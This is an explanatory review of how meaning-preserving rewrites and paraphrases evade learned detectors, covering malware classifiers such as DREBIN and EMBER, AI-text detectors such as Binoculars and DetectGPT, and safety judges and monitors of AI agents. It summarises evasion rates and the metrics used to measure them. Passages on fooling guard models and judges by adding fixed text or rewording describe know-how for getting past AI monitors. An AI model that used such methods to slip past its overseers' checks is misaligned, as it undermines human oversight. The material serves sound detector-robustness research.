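# Rewriting and paraphrase attacks on learned detectors: malware classifiers, AI-text detectors and AI monitors

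## What is a meaning-preserving rewrite, and how is a detector tested against it?

A learned detector is a trained model that scores an input and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Security firms use learned detectors to find malicious programs, teachers and publishers use them to look for text written by a language model, and AI companies use them to monitor their own systems. A meaning-preserving rewrite changes the form of a program or text but keeps its behaviour or meaning the same. Such a rewrite may evade a detector that has learned to recognise only some of the forms that the program or text can take. Researchers in all three fields have measured how these rewrites affect detectors, but they have counted different things, so readers need to know what each study counted to interpret its figures.

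Malware detection is the most familiar case. Google Play Protect, Android's built-in scanner, checks more than 350 billion apps a day, according to Google, and in 2025 its real-time scanning identified over 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google's store. When it finds one, it warns the user or blocks the app. As an example of AI-text detection, *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a hypothetical instructor who pastes a perhaps too orderly biology essay into a detector and gets the verdict "98% AI-generated".

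The third kind of detector is the monitor, which reads an AI system's outputs, actions or reasoning and flags misbehaviour. OpenAI runs one over its internal coding agents, as Tarre reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). After a session ends, a model reviews the tools the agent used and the reasoning it wrote, and passes suspicious cases to people. The reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts is its chain of thought, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The evidence also often involves two similar kinds of detector. A guard model is built to label messages or agent actions as safe or unsafe, and a judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output or behaviour.

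### What has to stay the same

A rewrite preserves a program's meaning if the program still behaves the same way, but no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave identically. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines equivalence through tests, alongside other constraints that make a rewritten program realistic. Two programs count as equivalent if they agree on every test in a chosen suite, for instance by producing the same output from a given input. The tests may miss differences in behaviour that the suite doesn't cover.

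A paraphrase must keep the meaning of the original, but no one can check this by running the text, as they could with a program. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, relied on a similarity score between the original and the altered text. The score was 0.92 after about a fifth of the words were swapped for synonyms, and 0.87 after a paraphrase by DIPPER, a model that rewords whole passages. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a small language model write paraphrases and then discard those that changed the meaning. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used a stricter check. Three annotators compared each pair of wordings on six points, such as scope, exceptions and burden of proof, and a pair was accepted only if all three found all six unchanged; 97% passed at the first attempt. The choice of check matters when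 a detector changes its verdict, because the rewrite may have changed something relevant in the text. A similarity score can't rule this out, since one altered word can reverse the meaning of a sentence while hardly changing the score. Agreement among all three annotators makes such a change much less likely.

A rewrite used to test an AI monitor must preserve the action, or the content behind the words. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need to check paraphrases by keeping a model's reply unchanged, byte for byte, and adding a fixed piece of text before or after it. A disclaimer adds only tone, but a refusal placed before harmful instructions also adds a claim, so a critic could object that the message as a whole now asserts something different. Zhou and colleagues therefore reported tone-only and claim-adding text separately.

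It also matters whether a test rewords the item being judged or the judge's instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, kept the item identical and reworded the instructions, and Weng and colleagues reworded the safety policy that the judge applies. Someone who writes a harmful message controls its wording but normally can't change the monitor's instructions. These experiments therefore measure how consistent a judge is, which is probably related to how easily someone could evade it but isn't the same quantity.

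### Labels that follow meaning and labels that follow origin

Suppose a detector flags an original and passes the rewrite. Whether the pass is a mistake depends on what the label describes.

A program is labelled "malicious" because of its behaviour, so a rewrite that keeps the behaviour keeps the label. A program that steals passwords still steals them after someone rearranges its code. The same is true of harmful outputs. A threat is still a threat whether it is written in formal prose or slang, and an agent that deleted a file against orders still deleted it, however it describes the act. For both malware and harmful outputs, if a meaning-preserving rewrite of a target changes the detector's verdict from "flag" to "pass", the new verdict is an error by definition.

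In AI-text detection, the label describes how a text was produced, so a paraphrase may change the label even when it preserves the meaning. If a student rewrites every sentence of a chatbot's essay by hand, it is no longer obvious that the essay counts as AI-written. Similarly, a student's own essay may count as AI-written after a chatbot rewords it.

Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, found two conventions for deciding who wrote a paraphrased text. Studies that treat paraphrase as an attack assume that the text keeps its original author. Studies that have language models paraphrase human writing to build collections of AI text assume that the author changes. The choice greatly affects the results. In one test, a classifier assigned news articles to one of seven authors, a human source and six language models, and scored 0.72 out of 1 on the originals. After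 ChatGPT had paraphrased the articles once, the classifier scored 0.26 if the original author counted as the right answer and 0.65 if ChatGPT did. Across their datasets, a similar classifier mostly attributed ChatGPT's paraphrases to ChatGPT, so many of its answers were wrong only if the original author counted as the right answer.

Schnell describes a document as having a hidden production history Z and a visible text X. Whoever builds a dataset picks a rule g that turns the history into a label, Y = g(Z), and the detector has to recover Y from X alone. The label could depend on whether any machine-written words remain, whether most of the words came from a machine, or whether the first draft or the main argument did, and these rules can give the same document different labels. A rewrite changes X in every field. In AI-text detection it also changes Z, which may change the correct label.

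Real documents can mix human and AI writing, so anyone testing a detector has to choose a rule for labeling them. The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) uses "AI-generated text" to include texts that a person wrote and a model polished, texts that a model wrote and a person edited, and documents with passages of both kinds. Some newer work doesn't use a yes-or-no label. For example, *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) describes EditLens, a model that estimates how much AI editing a text has had.

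In a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell recounts, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now helped write them. Calling the 11.6% a false-positive rate assumes that an essay with AI-chosen vocabulary is still a human essay.

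When one machine paraphrases another machine's text, the result is machine text under nearly any rule, and a detector that labels it human-written has made an error. The ambiguous cases are human edits of AI text and AI edits of human text.

### Rewriting with and without a detector in view

Incidental rewriting, such as ordinary paraphrase or translation, is done without regard to any detector. In adaptive rewriting, someone chooses rewrites, or trains a model to produce them, to lower a detector's score. Tests with incidental rewriting show how well a detector performs under normal variation in language or code, while tests with adaptive rewriting show how well it performs against an opponent.

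The results can differ widely. Shill and Nandi ran DIPPER once over machine-written texts and found that Binoculars, a detector that compares the word predictions of two language models, still caught 68% of them, down from 74%. They contrast this with Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in which a paraphraser trained with reinforcement learning to evade detection reduced average detection to 0.1%. The gap is too large to ignore, although it isn't a clean measurement because the two studies used different detectors and texts.

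Some rewriting falls between the two categories. Zhou and colleagues placed fixed sentences around replies to target safety judges in general, but did not optimise them against any one judge. Synonym swaps from a standard benchmark are similar. Good results against incidental rewriting give only weak grounds for trusting a detector when someone has a motive to evade it. If a detector already fails on ordinary paraphrase, though, it is unlikely to do better against a determined opponent.

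### The object and its numbers

A detector works on numbers derived from a program or an essay. Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of number lists the feature space. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into a list of n numbers, φ(z) = x. DREBIN, an Android malware classifier, turns each app into a long list of ones and zeros, each recording whether the app contains some component, such as a particular permission or web address. The definition also covers neural networks, where the numbers may be internal values that no person ever looks at.

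An attacker can often calculate which change to a detector's input features would lower its score, but often can't make exactly that change in a working object. This is rarely a problem for images, because the features are pixel values and an attacker can set a pixel to any value in its range. It is harder for programs because the mapping from programs to features has no inverse: several programs can share one list of features, and some lists match no program.

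Suppose the calculation requires adding one feature to an app, a call to a certain system function. The call needs valid parameters, and the app has to import whatever the call depends on. These additions introduce further features, which Pierazzi and colleagues name side-effect features and write as η. If x is the original feature list and δ is the change the calculation requires, the working program's feature list is x + δ + η. In general, nobody can work out η in advance, and it may raise or lower the score.

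They also proved that a successful rewrite of the real object can exist only if a successful change exists among the permitted changes to its features. So if no permitted feature change gets past a detector, no rewrite does either. The relation runs only one way, so a study that alters only feature lists and finds that the detector fails has not yet shown that any working program would defeat it. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) says attacks on malware classifiers are harder than attacks in other domains because the feature mapping cannot be inverted, the program must keep working, and changes have side effects. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that image research usually assumes a small change to the input, an assumption that fails for malware.

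The issue also arises outside malware. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) distinguishes unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, from realistic ones in text classification and botnet detection. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, and changing those numbers slightly can produce a list that corresponds to no word.

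### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Pinneri and Louizos give an example of a score and a threshold. A guard model rated the reply "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98 for safety, and the reply "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." at 0.41. With the threshold at 0.5, the model labels the first safe and the second unsafe, although both are refusals.

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless or human-made items that a detector wrongly flags, and it depends heavily on the threshold. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures from RAID, a large benchmark of human and machine text. The detector Fast-DetectGPT flagged 47.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.25 and 1.7% at 0.95. Another detector, LLMDet, still flagged 75.3% at 0.95, while Binoculars flagged 0.07% at 0.25. The same score evidently means something different for each detector, so comparing them at the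 same threshold is pointless.

Researchers therefore fix the false-positive rate (FPR) and set the threshold to match. The detection rate at 1% FPR is the share of target items a detector catches when its threshold wrongly flags 1% of the other class. Shill and Nandi set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of half their unaltered human documents and measured everything on the other half, where the thresholds flagged 1.1% of human documents in one collection and 0.9% in another. That agreement holds for text of the same kind, but in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), detectors with thresholds set at 1% FPR on benchmark text had higher false-positive rates on real web pages. The errors clustered within particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

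AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random target item above a random non-target item, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested publicly available detectors on Kazakh text and found one with an AUROC of 0.292 that flagged 81.4% of the human passages. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector usually scored human passages as more machine-like than machine-written ones.

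AUROC and the detection rate at 1% FPR can move in opposite directions. When DIPPER paraphrased only the machine-written texts, the AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.854 to 0.935 while its detection rate fell from 74% to 68%. Shill and Nandi found that paraphrasing made the machine texts' scores more uniform. AUROC averages over all pairs of human and machine texts, so it rises when the lowest-scoring machine texts score higher. The detection rate at 1% FPR depends only on how many machine texts score above nearly every human text, so it falls when the highest-scoring machine texts score lower. The detection rate is more useful to anyone who has to act on alarms and can tolerate few false ones.

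The practical effect of a fall in detection also depends on how rare the targets are. In the same study, synonym substitution cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%. If 100 of 10,000 texts were machine-written and only those were rewritten, the detector would catch about 30 of them instead of 74, and the 9,900 human texts would be unchanged.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
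| Targets caught | 74 | 30 |
| Targets missed | 26 | 70 |
| False alarms (1% of 9,900) | 99 | 99 |
| All alarms | 173 | 129 |
| Share of alarms that are correct (precision) | 43% | 23% |

Most alarms are false even before the rewriting, and more than three in four are false afterwards. There are also fewer alarms after the rewriting, which someone who looks only at the alarms could mistake for an improvement. If half of the 10,000 texts were targets, precision would fall only from 98.7% to 96.8%, though the number of missed targets would rise from 1,300 to 3,500. Schnell also illustrates the effect of base rates with a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Its alarms are right about 16% of the time if one essay in a hundred is AI-generated, and 95% of the time if half are.

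### Flips and the noise beneath them

Many judges return a verdict without a score, so researchers measure the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that change when an input is reworded. The flip rate needs a baseline because language models can give different answers to identical inputs, even at the setting that should make their output most repeatable. This baseline, called the noise floor, is the share of verdicts that change when the same input is judged again or changed only trivially.

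If a judge grades 1,000 items and changes 60 verdicts when the items are reworded, its flip rate is 6%. If it changes 40 when the original items are rerun, its noise floor is 4%. Only the difference of 2 percentage points, which Weng and colleagues call the excess flip rate, counts as an effect of wording. One of their judges, GPT-5.4-mini, changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts on reworded policies, and without a baseline it would have looked like the least stable of the four small models they tested. But it also changed 6.8% on identical reruns, and its overall excess of 1.1 points was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Zhou and colleagues measured noise floors from 0.3% to 4.8% among the language models on their panel. The noisiest, DeepSeek, had a noise floor above every one of its flip rates, and they drew no conclusion about its sensitivity to style.

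Subtracting the rate at which verdicts change on a rerun from the rate at which they change on rewording is misleading when the judge is very noisy. A judge that decided by coin toss would change half its verdicts in both cases, so the difference would be zero and the judge would appear perfectly steady. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn of a milder version of this effect, in which a judge already disagrees with itself so often that rewording can't lower its agreement much further. They decline to interpret a result when the judge's agreement with itself is below 90%.

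The floor is also an estimate. *Exact on Paper* (2026), which studies how technical shortcuts in running language models affect graded answers, compared three reruns of the same requests and found that pairs of reruns differed on 0.74% to 1.83% of items. It recommends at least three reruns.

Flip rates from different papers are seldom directly comparable. Zhou and colleagues count only replies that the judge first graded correctly, and their noise floor is the share of items on which three repeated verdicts are not all the same. Weng and colleagues use the share of disagreeing pairs among three reruns. When only two verdicts are possible, any split among three reruns makes two of the three pairs disagree, so a noise floor of 4.8% by Zhou's method is 3.2% by Weng's. The label flip rate of Pinneri and Louizos differs more, because it counts an item if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict.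 If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 6% chance of changing the verdict, the label flip rate would be 46%.

A low flip rate is not evidence of accuracy, because a judge that called everything safe would never flip. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) therefore tests whether a judge's verdict stays the same under paraphrases and format changes, and whether it flips when an alteration changes the correct label.

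## How well do malware classifiers withstand rewritten programs?

Malware classifiers that analyze a program without running it do badly when someone rewrites malware to evade them. In experiments on research models, rewriting hid most of the malicious programs that the models had originally detected. Some published evasion rates are too high because researchers counted rewritten programs that no longer worked, but the rates are still high in experiments with stricter checks.

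### What static classifiers read

A static classifier classifies a program from its file alone. *MAB-MALWARE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested two for Windows programs, EMBER and MalConv. EMBER converts each file into 2,350 numbers, which a model made up of many decision trees turns into a score. Some of the numbers summarise the bytes, such as how often each byte value occurs. Others describe the file's header, its sections (the blocks that hold its code and data) and the functions it imports from other software. MalConv is a neural network that takes in the raw bytes and learns which patterns to use. On Android, DREBIN records which components an app contains. Other models use the control-flow graph, a map of which blocks of instructions can run after which others.

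Much of this information can change while the program's behaviour stays the same. Renaming a section of a Windows program does not affect how it runs, nor does changing bytes that no instruction uses. The instructions can also usually be written in more than one way. *Fool Me If You Can* (Uhm, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two different machine instructions that both set a register, a small storage slot in the processor, to zero. Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, make choices like this in ordinary use, so the same source code can produce quite different files under different settings.

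Programs also break more easily than text. Song and colleagues point out that changing a single byte in the wrong place can make a Windows file invalid or stop it from working. Researchers therefore usually choose from a fixed list of changes they expect won't break the program. These changes add material the program never uses, alter labels and other descriptive data, store text such as web addresses in another form, or replace and reorder instructions without affecting the result.

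Adding components to a malicious app can be enough to get it past DREBIN, which scores an app by summing the weights of its components. A component's weight is positive if it is typical of malware and negative if it is typical of harmless apps, and DREBIN flags the app if the total is above zero. Suppose an app's suspicious components add up to +3. If an attacker adds components whose weights add up to −4, the total falls to −1 and the app passes, although every suspicious component is still there. The attack works because DREBIN has learned which components tend to appear in harmless apps, but their presence is no evidence that an app is harmless.

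### Conditions for a realistic rewrite

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that a rewritten program z′ = T(z) has to meet. They call these the problem-space constraints.

- The rewrite T uses only available transformations, meaning changes that the attacker can really make to the original program z.
- It preserves semantics: z and z′ give the same result on every test in a chosen suite.
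- It is plausible, so a person who inspects z′ would take it for a genuine program.
- It leaves no artifacts that ordinary processing would remove. If a defender strips out redundant code before classifying the program, for example, z′ should come through unchanged.

The last condition matters because some evasion depends on a mistake that a defender can easily correct. Pierazzi and colleagues cite Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), who rewrote malicious PDF files and found that one classifier relied heavily on whether a file contained font objects. Fonts have little to do with whether a file is malicious, so a defender could remove that feature.

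Within these conditions, the attacker looks for the T that gives the lowest score once side-effect features are counted. The attack can succeed only if some change to the features would fool the classifier, but the existence of such a change is not always enough. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that it is enough if the attacker knows how to change any feature by any amount in a working program without disturbing the others. Attackers can seldom do this with programs, so one who knows exactly which features to change may still have to search for a working program with those changes.

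Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, illustrate the difficulty with a linear classifier that has three features. In a real app, hiding the feature with the largest weight also adds another feature, whose weight cancels the benefit, so a change that looked less useful works better. Pierazzi and colleagues had argued that an attacker generally can't calculate such side effects in advance. Scano and colleagues found that for DREBIN, simple text matching was enough to identify which features each of their changes would add or remove. Side effects therefore protect DREBIN less than the earlier work suggested, though they may be harder to predict for classifiers with less transparent features.

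### The DREBIN experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their account on 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They took the labels from VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines. They counted an app as harmless if no engine flagged it and as malicious if at least four did, and discarded apps flagged by one to three. They trained DREBIN on two-thirds of the remaining apps and tested it on the other third.

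The study also tested Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN. Sec-SVM limits how much weight any one feature can have, so an attacker has to change more features to move the score by the same amount. The study assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier, including its training data and every learned weight. The rewriting only added code, which came from harmless apps and never ran.

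Every app that the researchers' software managed to rewrite passed as harmless, whichever classifier they used. This held whether they aimed for a score just below the threshold or one well inside the range of harmless apps. The 100% rate excludes apps on which the software failed with an error. The table below counts those apps as still detected, since an attacker who couldn't rewrite an app would be left with the original.

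| Classifier and target score | Test malware caught before rewriting | Caught apps that the software could rewrite | Test malware still caught afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, just below the threshold | 90% | 89.5% | 9% |
| DREBIN, well below | 90% | 85% | 13% |
| Sec-SVM, just below the threshold | 69% | 80.4% | 14% |
| Sec-SVM, well below | 69% | 73.3% | 18% |

Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the errors to bugs in a research tool rather than a theoretical obstacle, so a better tool would probably bring the figures in the last column closer to zero. Even with the errors counted, hardening achieved little. Sec-SVM caught only 4 or 5 percentage points more of the rewritten malware than DREBIN did, and about 20 points less of the unaltered malware. That doesn't look like a good trade, though the comparison is rough because the two classifiers may have had different false-positive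 rates.

Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but this is easy in a real program because one piece of borrowed code adds many features at once. The apps rewritten to evade Sec-SVM were similar, on measures such as size, to those that evaded DREBIN, and in most cases adding the code took less than 100 seconds. The original evaluation of Sec-SVM measured robustness by the number of features an attacker must change, which Pierazzi and colleagues say overestimates the protection. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025), a later journal version of the work, adds experiments with adversarial training.

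### Rewritten programs that no longer work

An evasion rate is normally the number of rewritten files that a classifier passes, divided by the number of originals that it caught. If nobody checks whether the rewritten files work, the rate includes files that are harmless because the rewriting broke them. Suppose a classifier catches 1,000 malicious files but passes 500 of them after rewriting, for an evasion rate of 50%. If 300 of those 500 no longer work, only 200 working programs got past the classifier, and the true rate is 20%.

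The 60% is close to what Song and colleagues found for Gym-Malware, an earlier tool for rewriting Windows programs. After a single change by this tool, more than 60% of the files wouldn't run or behaved differently. An attack may apply several changes, each of which could break the file. Song and colleagues wrote safer versions of most of the changes, and the share of files that behaved differently after one change fell below 4%. So the damage came mostly from careless editing, and Windows programs can be rewritten safely with more care. Their software also checks whether each file that evades detection still behaves the same, and tries again from the original if it doesn't.

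Song and colleagues used this tool to rewrite files that each classifier had detected, and 74.4% then evaded EMBER and 97.72% evaded MalConv. A competing tool, which combined and mutated its most successful rewrites over many rounds, had evasion rates of 50.0% and 63.6%. Song and colleagues' evasion rates against the static scanners of three leading antivirus products were between 32% and 48%.

They then removed every change that an evasive file didn't need. Usually only one or two changes remained, and sometimes a single byte was enough. One-byte changes got 33 files past one antivirus product, 32 past another and 3 past the third. In these cases the product was probably relying on an exact fingerprint of the file, which any alteration destroys. EMBER wasn't vulnerable to changes this small, but it was easier to evade overall than any of the commercial products. Counting changed bytes is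 therefore a poor way to rank detectors, because each additional change takes the attacker little effort. Counting changed features overrated Sec-SVM for much the same reason.

Android research has a similar problem with broken programs. Pierazzi and colleagues criticised an earlier attack for breaking most of the apps it altered, and they designed theirs so that the added code could never run. They also checked that the rewritten apps installed and started on a phone emulator. Scano and colleagues consider that check too weak because malicious code often runs in the background, so an app can open normally even if its harmful part has stopped working. They reviewed ten earlier Android attacks, none of which had been tested by comparing detailed records of what the app did before and after rewriting. They rate the share of working apps as low for several of these attacks, including the one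 by Pierazzi and colleagues.

Scano and colleagues were presenting a rival tool, so they had a motive to find fault with earlier ones. But their objection to the testing is reasonable, and they tested their own apps more strictly. They ran each original and its rewritten version on a physical phone, looked for crashes, and checked that the rewritten version still called the system functions that the original called. An app that sends the wrong data could still pass this test, but a broken app is much less likely to pass it than a test that only checks whether the app opens.

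Under these conditions, the rewritten apps still evaded four research detectors at high rates, and commercial scanners on VirusTotal made about half as many detections. Better testing has lowered confidence in the older figures, including the 100% in the DREBIN experiment, but it hasn't shown that the classifiers are robust.

### Malicious Python packages

Source code can be rewritten in more ways than a compiled Windows program, because a programming language offers many ways to write the same thing. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) studied malicious packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Detectors for such packages look for suspicious text, such as web addresses and system commands, and for calls to sensitive functions. The researchers disguised the text, renamed parts of the code, added code with no effect, and rewrote function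 calls in equivalent forms. They then searched automatically for the combination of these changes that most reduced a detector's score.

The rewritten packages evaded several existing detectors with an 87.42% success rate. To preserve the packages' behaviour, Montaruli and colleagues used only changes that are equivalent under Python's rules. They also ran unit tests on the changes and tried them on some real malicious packages. This is reasonable evidence that the behaviour was preserved, though less direct than comparing every package's behaviour before and after rewriting.

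They also retrained their own detector on rewritten packages, which made it 2.5 times as robust to the same kinds of rewriting. A detector can still be weak after such an improvement. If attackers succeeded 87.42% of the time, the detector caught about 12.6% of rewritten packages, and catching 2.5 times as many would bring that to about 31%.

The benefit was much smaller on real uploads. Montaruli and colleagues ran both versions of the detector on 122,398 PyPI packages over 80 days. The retrained version found six more malicious packages with disguised code than the original, an increase of 10%, but two fewer undisguised ones. The benefit was probably smaller because the uploaders hadn't tailored their disguises to this detector, whereas the laboratory test used rewriting that adapted to it.

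The threshold also affects how easy evasion is, because a lower threshold means a rewrite has to reduce a package's score further before it passes. PyPI started a trial of malware scanning in 2020 and ended it two years later because of the number of false alarms, so a detector for PyPI has to raise few of them. Montaruli and colleagues set theirs to a false-positive rate of 0.1% and ran it on 91,949 packages over 37 days. It found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised 2.18 false alarms a day. A software company that monitored only the 1,596 packages it used could accept a false-positive rate of 10%, and still had only 1.24 false alarms a day. That higher rate comes from a lower threshold, so the same detector may be easier to evade on a public repository than inside a company.

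### Which designs hold up when machine code changes

Uhm and colleagues tested six models that estimate whether two pieces of machine code are similar. Analysts can use such models to group related malware or to recognise known code in an unfamiliar file, though the models don't decide whether a program is malicious. If rewriting makes two versions of the same function look unrelated, the analyst misses the match. The researchers applied eight kinds of meaning-preserving rewrite to 620 programs and tested the models on the resulting 9,565 variants.

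A model's resilience depended on how it represented the code. BinShot, which doesn't use the control-flow graph, was vulnerable when blocks of instructions were reordered in the file. Gemini and Genius, which do use the graph, were more resilient. Reordering the blocks changes the input to a model that processes instructions in file order, but the graph stays the same because the change doesn't affect which block can run after which.

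The protection is specific to that kind of rewriting. Other rewrites in the study insert false branches or reorganise the flow of a whole function. These alter the graph, so a model that depends on it has no obvious advantage against them. A representation helps against changes that leave it unaltered, so a defender needs to know which changes to expect.

The models also differ in how much code they can take in. BinShot accepts at most 256 tokens, one per instruction, while Gemini and Genius have no fixed limit. To compare the models fairly, Uhm and colleagues limited how many instructions or bytes a rewrite could add. These limits, and the number of equivalent ways to write an instruction, restrict what a rewrite can achieve against a given model.

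Uhm and colleagues also tried to cause the opposite error, in which a model classifies unrelated pieces of code as similar. Their most successful attack worked every time and added an average of only 14.75 instructions. They expected this to be harder than hiding a real match, because the attacker has to make the code resemble a particular target rather than just differ from the original. They also found that the rewriting made the models rely on different parts of the code.

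The software that produced the variants failed to apply one full set of changes to 23 of the 620 programs within the two-hour limit. An attacker with more time might have succeeded on those too.

### Which programs and which attackers the rates describe

All of these rates are for static analysis. Song and colleagues tested only the static part of each antivirus product. A product that also runs a suspicious program and observes it has more evidence.

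The rates also depend on which programs the researchers chose. Song and colleagues used 5,000 files that more than 80% of the engines on VirusTotal had flagged and that had behaved maliciously in an isolated test environment. The results may differ for new or unusual programs, which are less clearly malware. In the DREBIN experiment, Pierazzi and colleagues divided the apps between training and testing at random, so the classifier was trained on apps from the same period as the test apps. They did this to separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of malware changing over time. Both affect a classifier in use, and its detection rate may have fallen before anyone tries to evade it.

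The attackers also had different amounts of information. The attacker in the DREBIN experiment knew everything about the classifier. Montaruli and colleagues let their attacker see the detector's score after each attempt, while Song and colleagues revealed only the verdict. An attacker who saw only verdicts still got nearly all of the detected files past MalConv. But files that evaded one detector didn't always evade another. In the tests by Song and colleagues, more than 80% of the files that evaded one machine-learning classifier also evaded another, but less than 7% carried over between those classifiers and the commercial antivirus products. A high evasion rate against a research model is therefore weak evidence that the same files would get past a commercial product.

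## How well do AI-text detectors withstand paraphrase?

How much paraphrasing weakens an AI-text detector depends mostly on the paraphrasing method. One pass by DIPPER, the standard paraphrasing model in this research, now weakens the best detectors only slightly and sometimes makes machine-written text easier to detect. Synonym substitution and translation into another language and back weaken detectors far more. Paraphrasers built to evade detectors can reduce detection rates to nearly zero, though some also change the text's meaning.

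### Predictable words and labelled examples

*Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors into two main families. Detectors in the first measure properties of the text, mainly how predictable its words are to a language model. Those in the second are classifiers trained on texts labelled as human or machine.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a program that writes by following those probabilities picks likely words more often than a person does. The simplest detector in the first family averages the logarithms of the probabilities:

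L(x) = (1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n words, and p is the probability the model gives that word, given the words before it. The higher L(x) is, the more machine-like the text. DetectGPT, an early refinement, changes a few words and measures how far the text's probability drops. The drop is usually larger for machine text, because a change is likely to remove a word to which the model gave a high probability. Fast-DetectGPT estimates nearly the same quantity in a single run of the model.

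An odd prompt can make a machine write surprising text, which the simplest detector would classify as human. Binoculars corrects for this with two related language models. It divides the text's perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to one model, by its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

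Paraphrase should make these detectors less accurate by replacing words that the original model produced because they were likely. But if the paraphraser is also a language model, it tends to produce likely words too, and the new text may be as predictable as the old.

A trained classifier learns which words and stylistic habits distinguish its human examples from its machine examples. Paraphrase can produce text unlike either set. Wu and colleagues note that such classifiers often do worse on text that differs from their training data, such as text from another model or on another subject. RADAR, which was trained against a paraphraser, should handle paraphrased text better.

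### The 2023 result

The best-known evidence comes from Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphraser, by training it on passages from different English translations of the same novels. They had GPT2-XL, a small early language model, continue passages from Wikipedia. The detector DetectGPT detected 70.3% of these texts at a 1% false positive rate. It detected 28.7% after one pass of DIPPER at its mildest setting and 4.6% after one pass at its strongest. Even at the strongest setting, 94% of the paraphrases were closer to their originals, on an automatic similarity measure, than a typical human paraphrase is.

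The other detectors of this kind caught little of the text even before paraphrase. On the same texts, GPTZero, a commercial detector, fell from 13.9% to 1.2%, and OpenAI's own classifier fell from 21.6% to 14.8%. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. DetectGPT's fall from 70.3% to 4.6% is a real result, but it describes one early detector on the output of one weak model, GPT2-XL. On text from the much larger GPT-3.5, DetectGPT caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate, even before paraphrase.

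### DIPPER against newer detectors

Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors against DIPPER in 2026. Seven measure how predictable a text is: Binoculars, three versions of Fast-DetectGPT built on different language models, the newer Lastde, and two older statistics, log-likelihood and log-rank. The other two, RADAR and a RoBERTa model trained on ChatGPT's answers, are classifiers. They drew 720 machine texts and 1,440 human texts from RAID, and the same number of each from DetectRL, a benchmark with different subjects and generators. The table gives detection rates at 1% FPR.

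| Detector | RAID, unaltered | RAID, DIPPER | RAID, synonyms | DetectRL, unaltered | DetectRL, DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 30% | 73% | 78% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 69% | 59% | 22% | 65% | 72% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 58% | 53% | 23% | 57% | 58% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 38% | 26% | 11% | 40% | 37% |
| Lastde | 41% | 18% | 9% | 56% | 63% |
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 6% | 9% | 42% | 37% |
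| Log-rank | 23% | 7% | 9% | 46% | 45% |
| RADAR | 24% | 21% | 16% | 41% | 55% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 19% | 17% | 17% | 17% |

On RAID, all nine detectors caught fewer texts after DIPPER, yet AUROC rose for five of them.

Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 after DIPPER because machine texts that stayed below the threshold ranked higher relative to human texts. The threshold lies above 99% of human texts, so the 74% of machine texts that Binoculars originally caught contribute about 0.74 to the original AUROC. The rest comes from the 26% it missed, so a missed text must have outranked roughly 45% of human texts on average. After DIPPER, the same calculation gives about 80%.

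The six-point fall in Binoculars' detection rate is uncertain, since Shill and Nandi's confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 13. On DetectRL, paraphrasing with DIPPER raised the detection rate of five detectors, including Binoculars and RADAR, and lowered it for three. Shill and Nandi's conclusion that every detector catches fewer paraphrased texts therefore holds on RAID but not on DetectRL.

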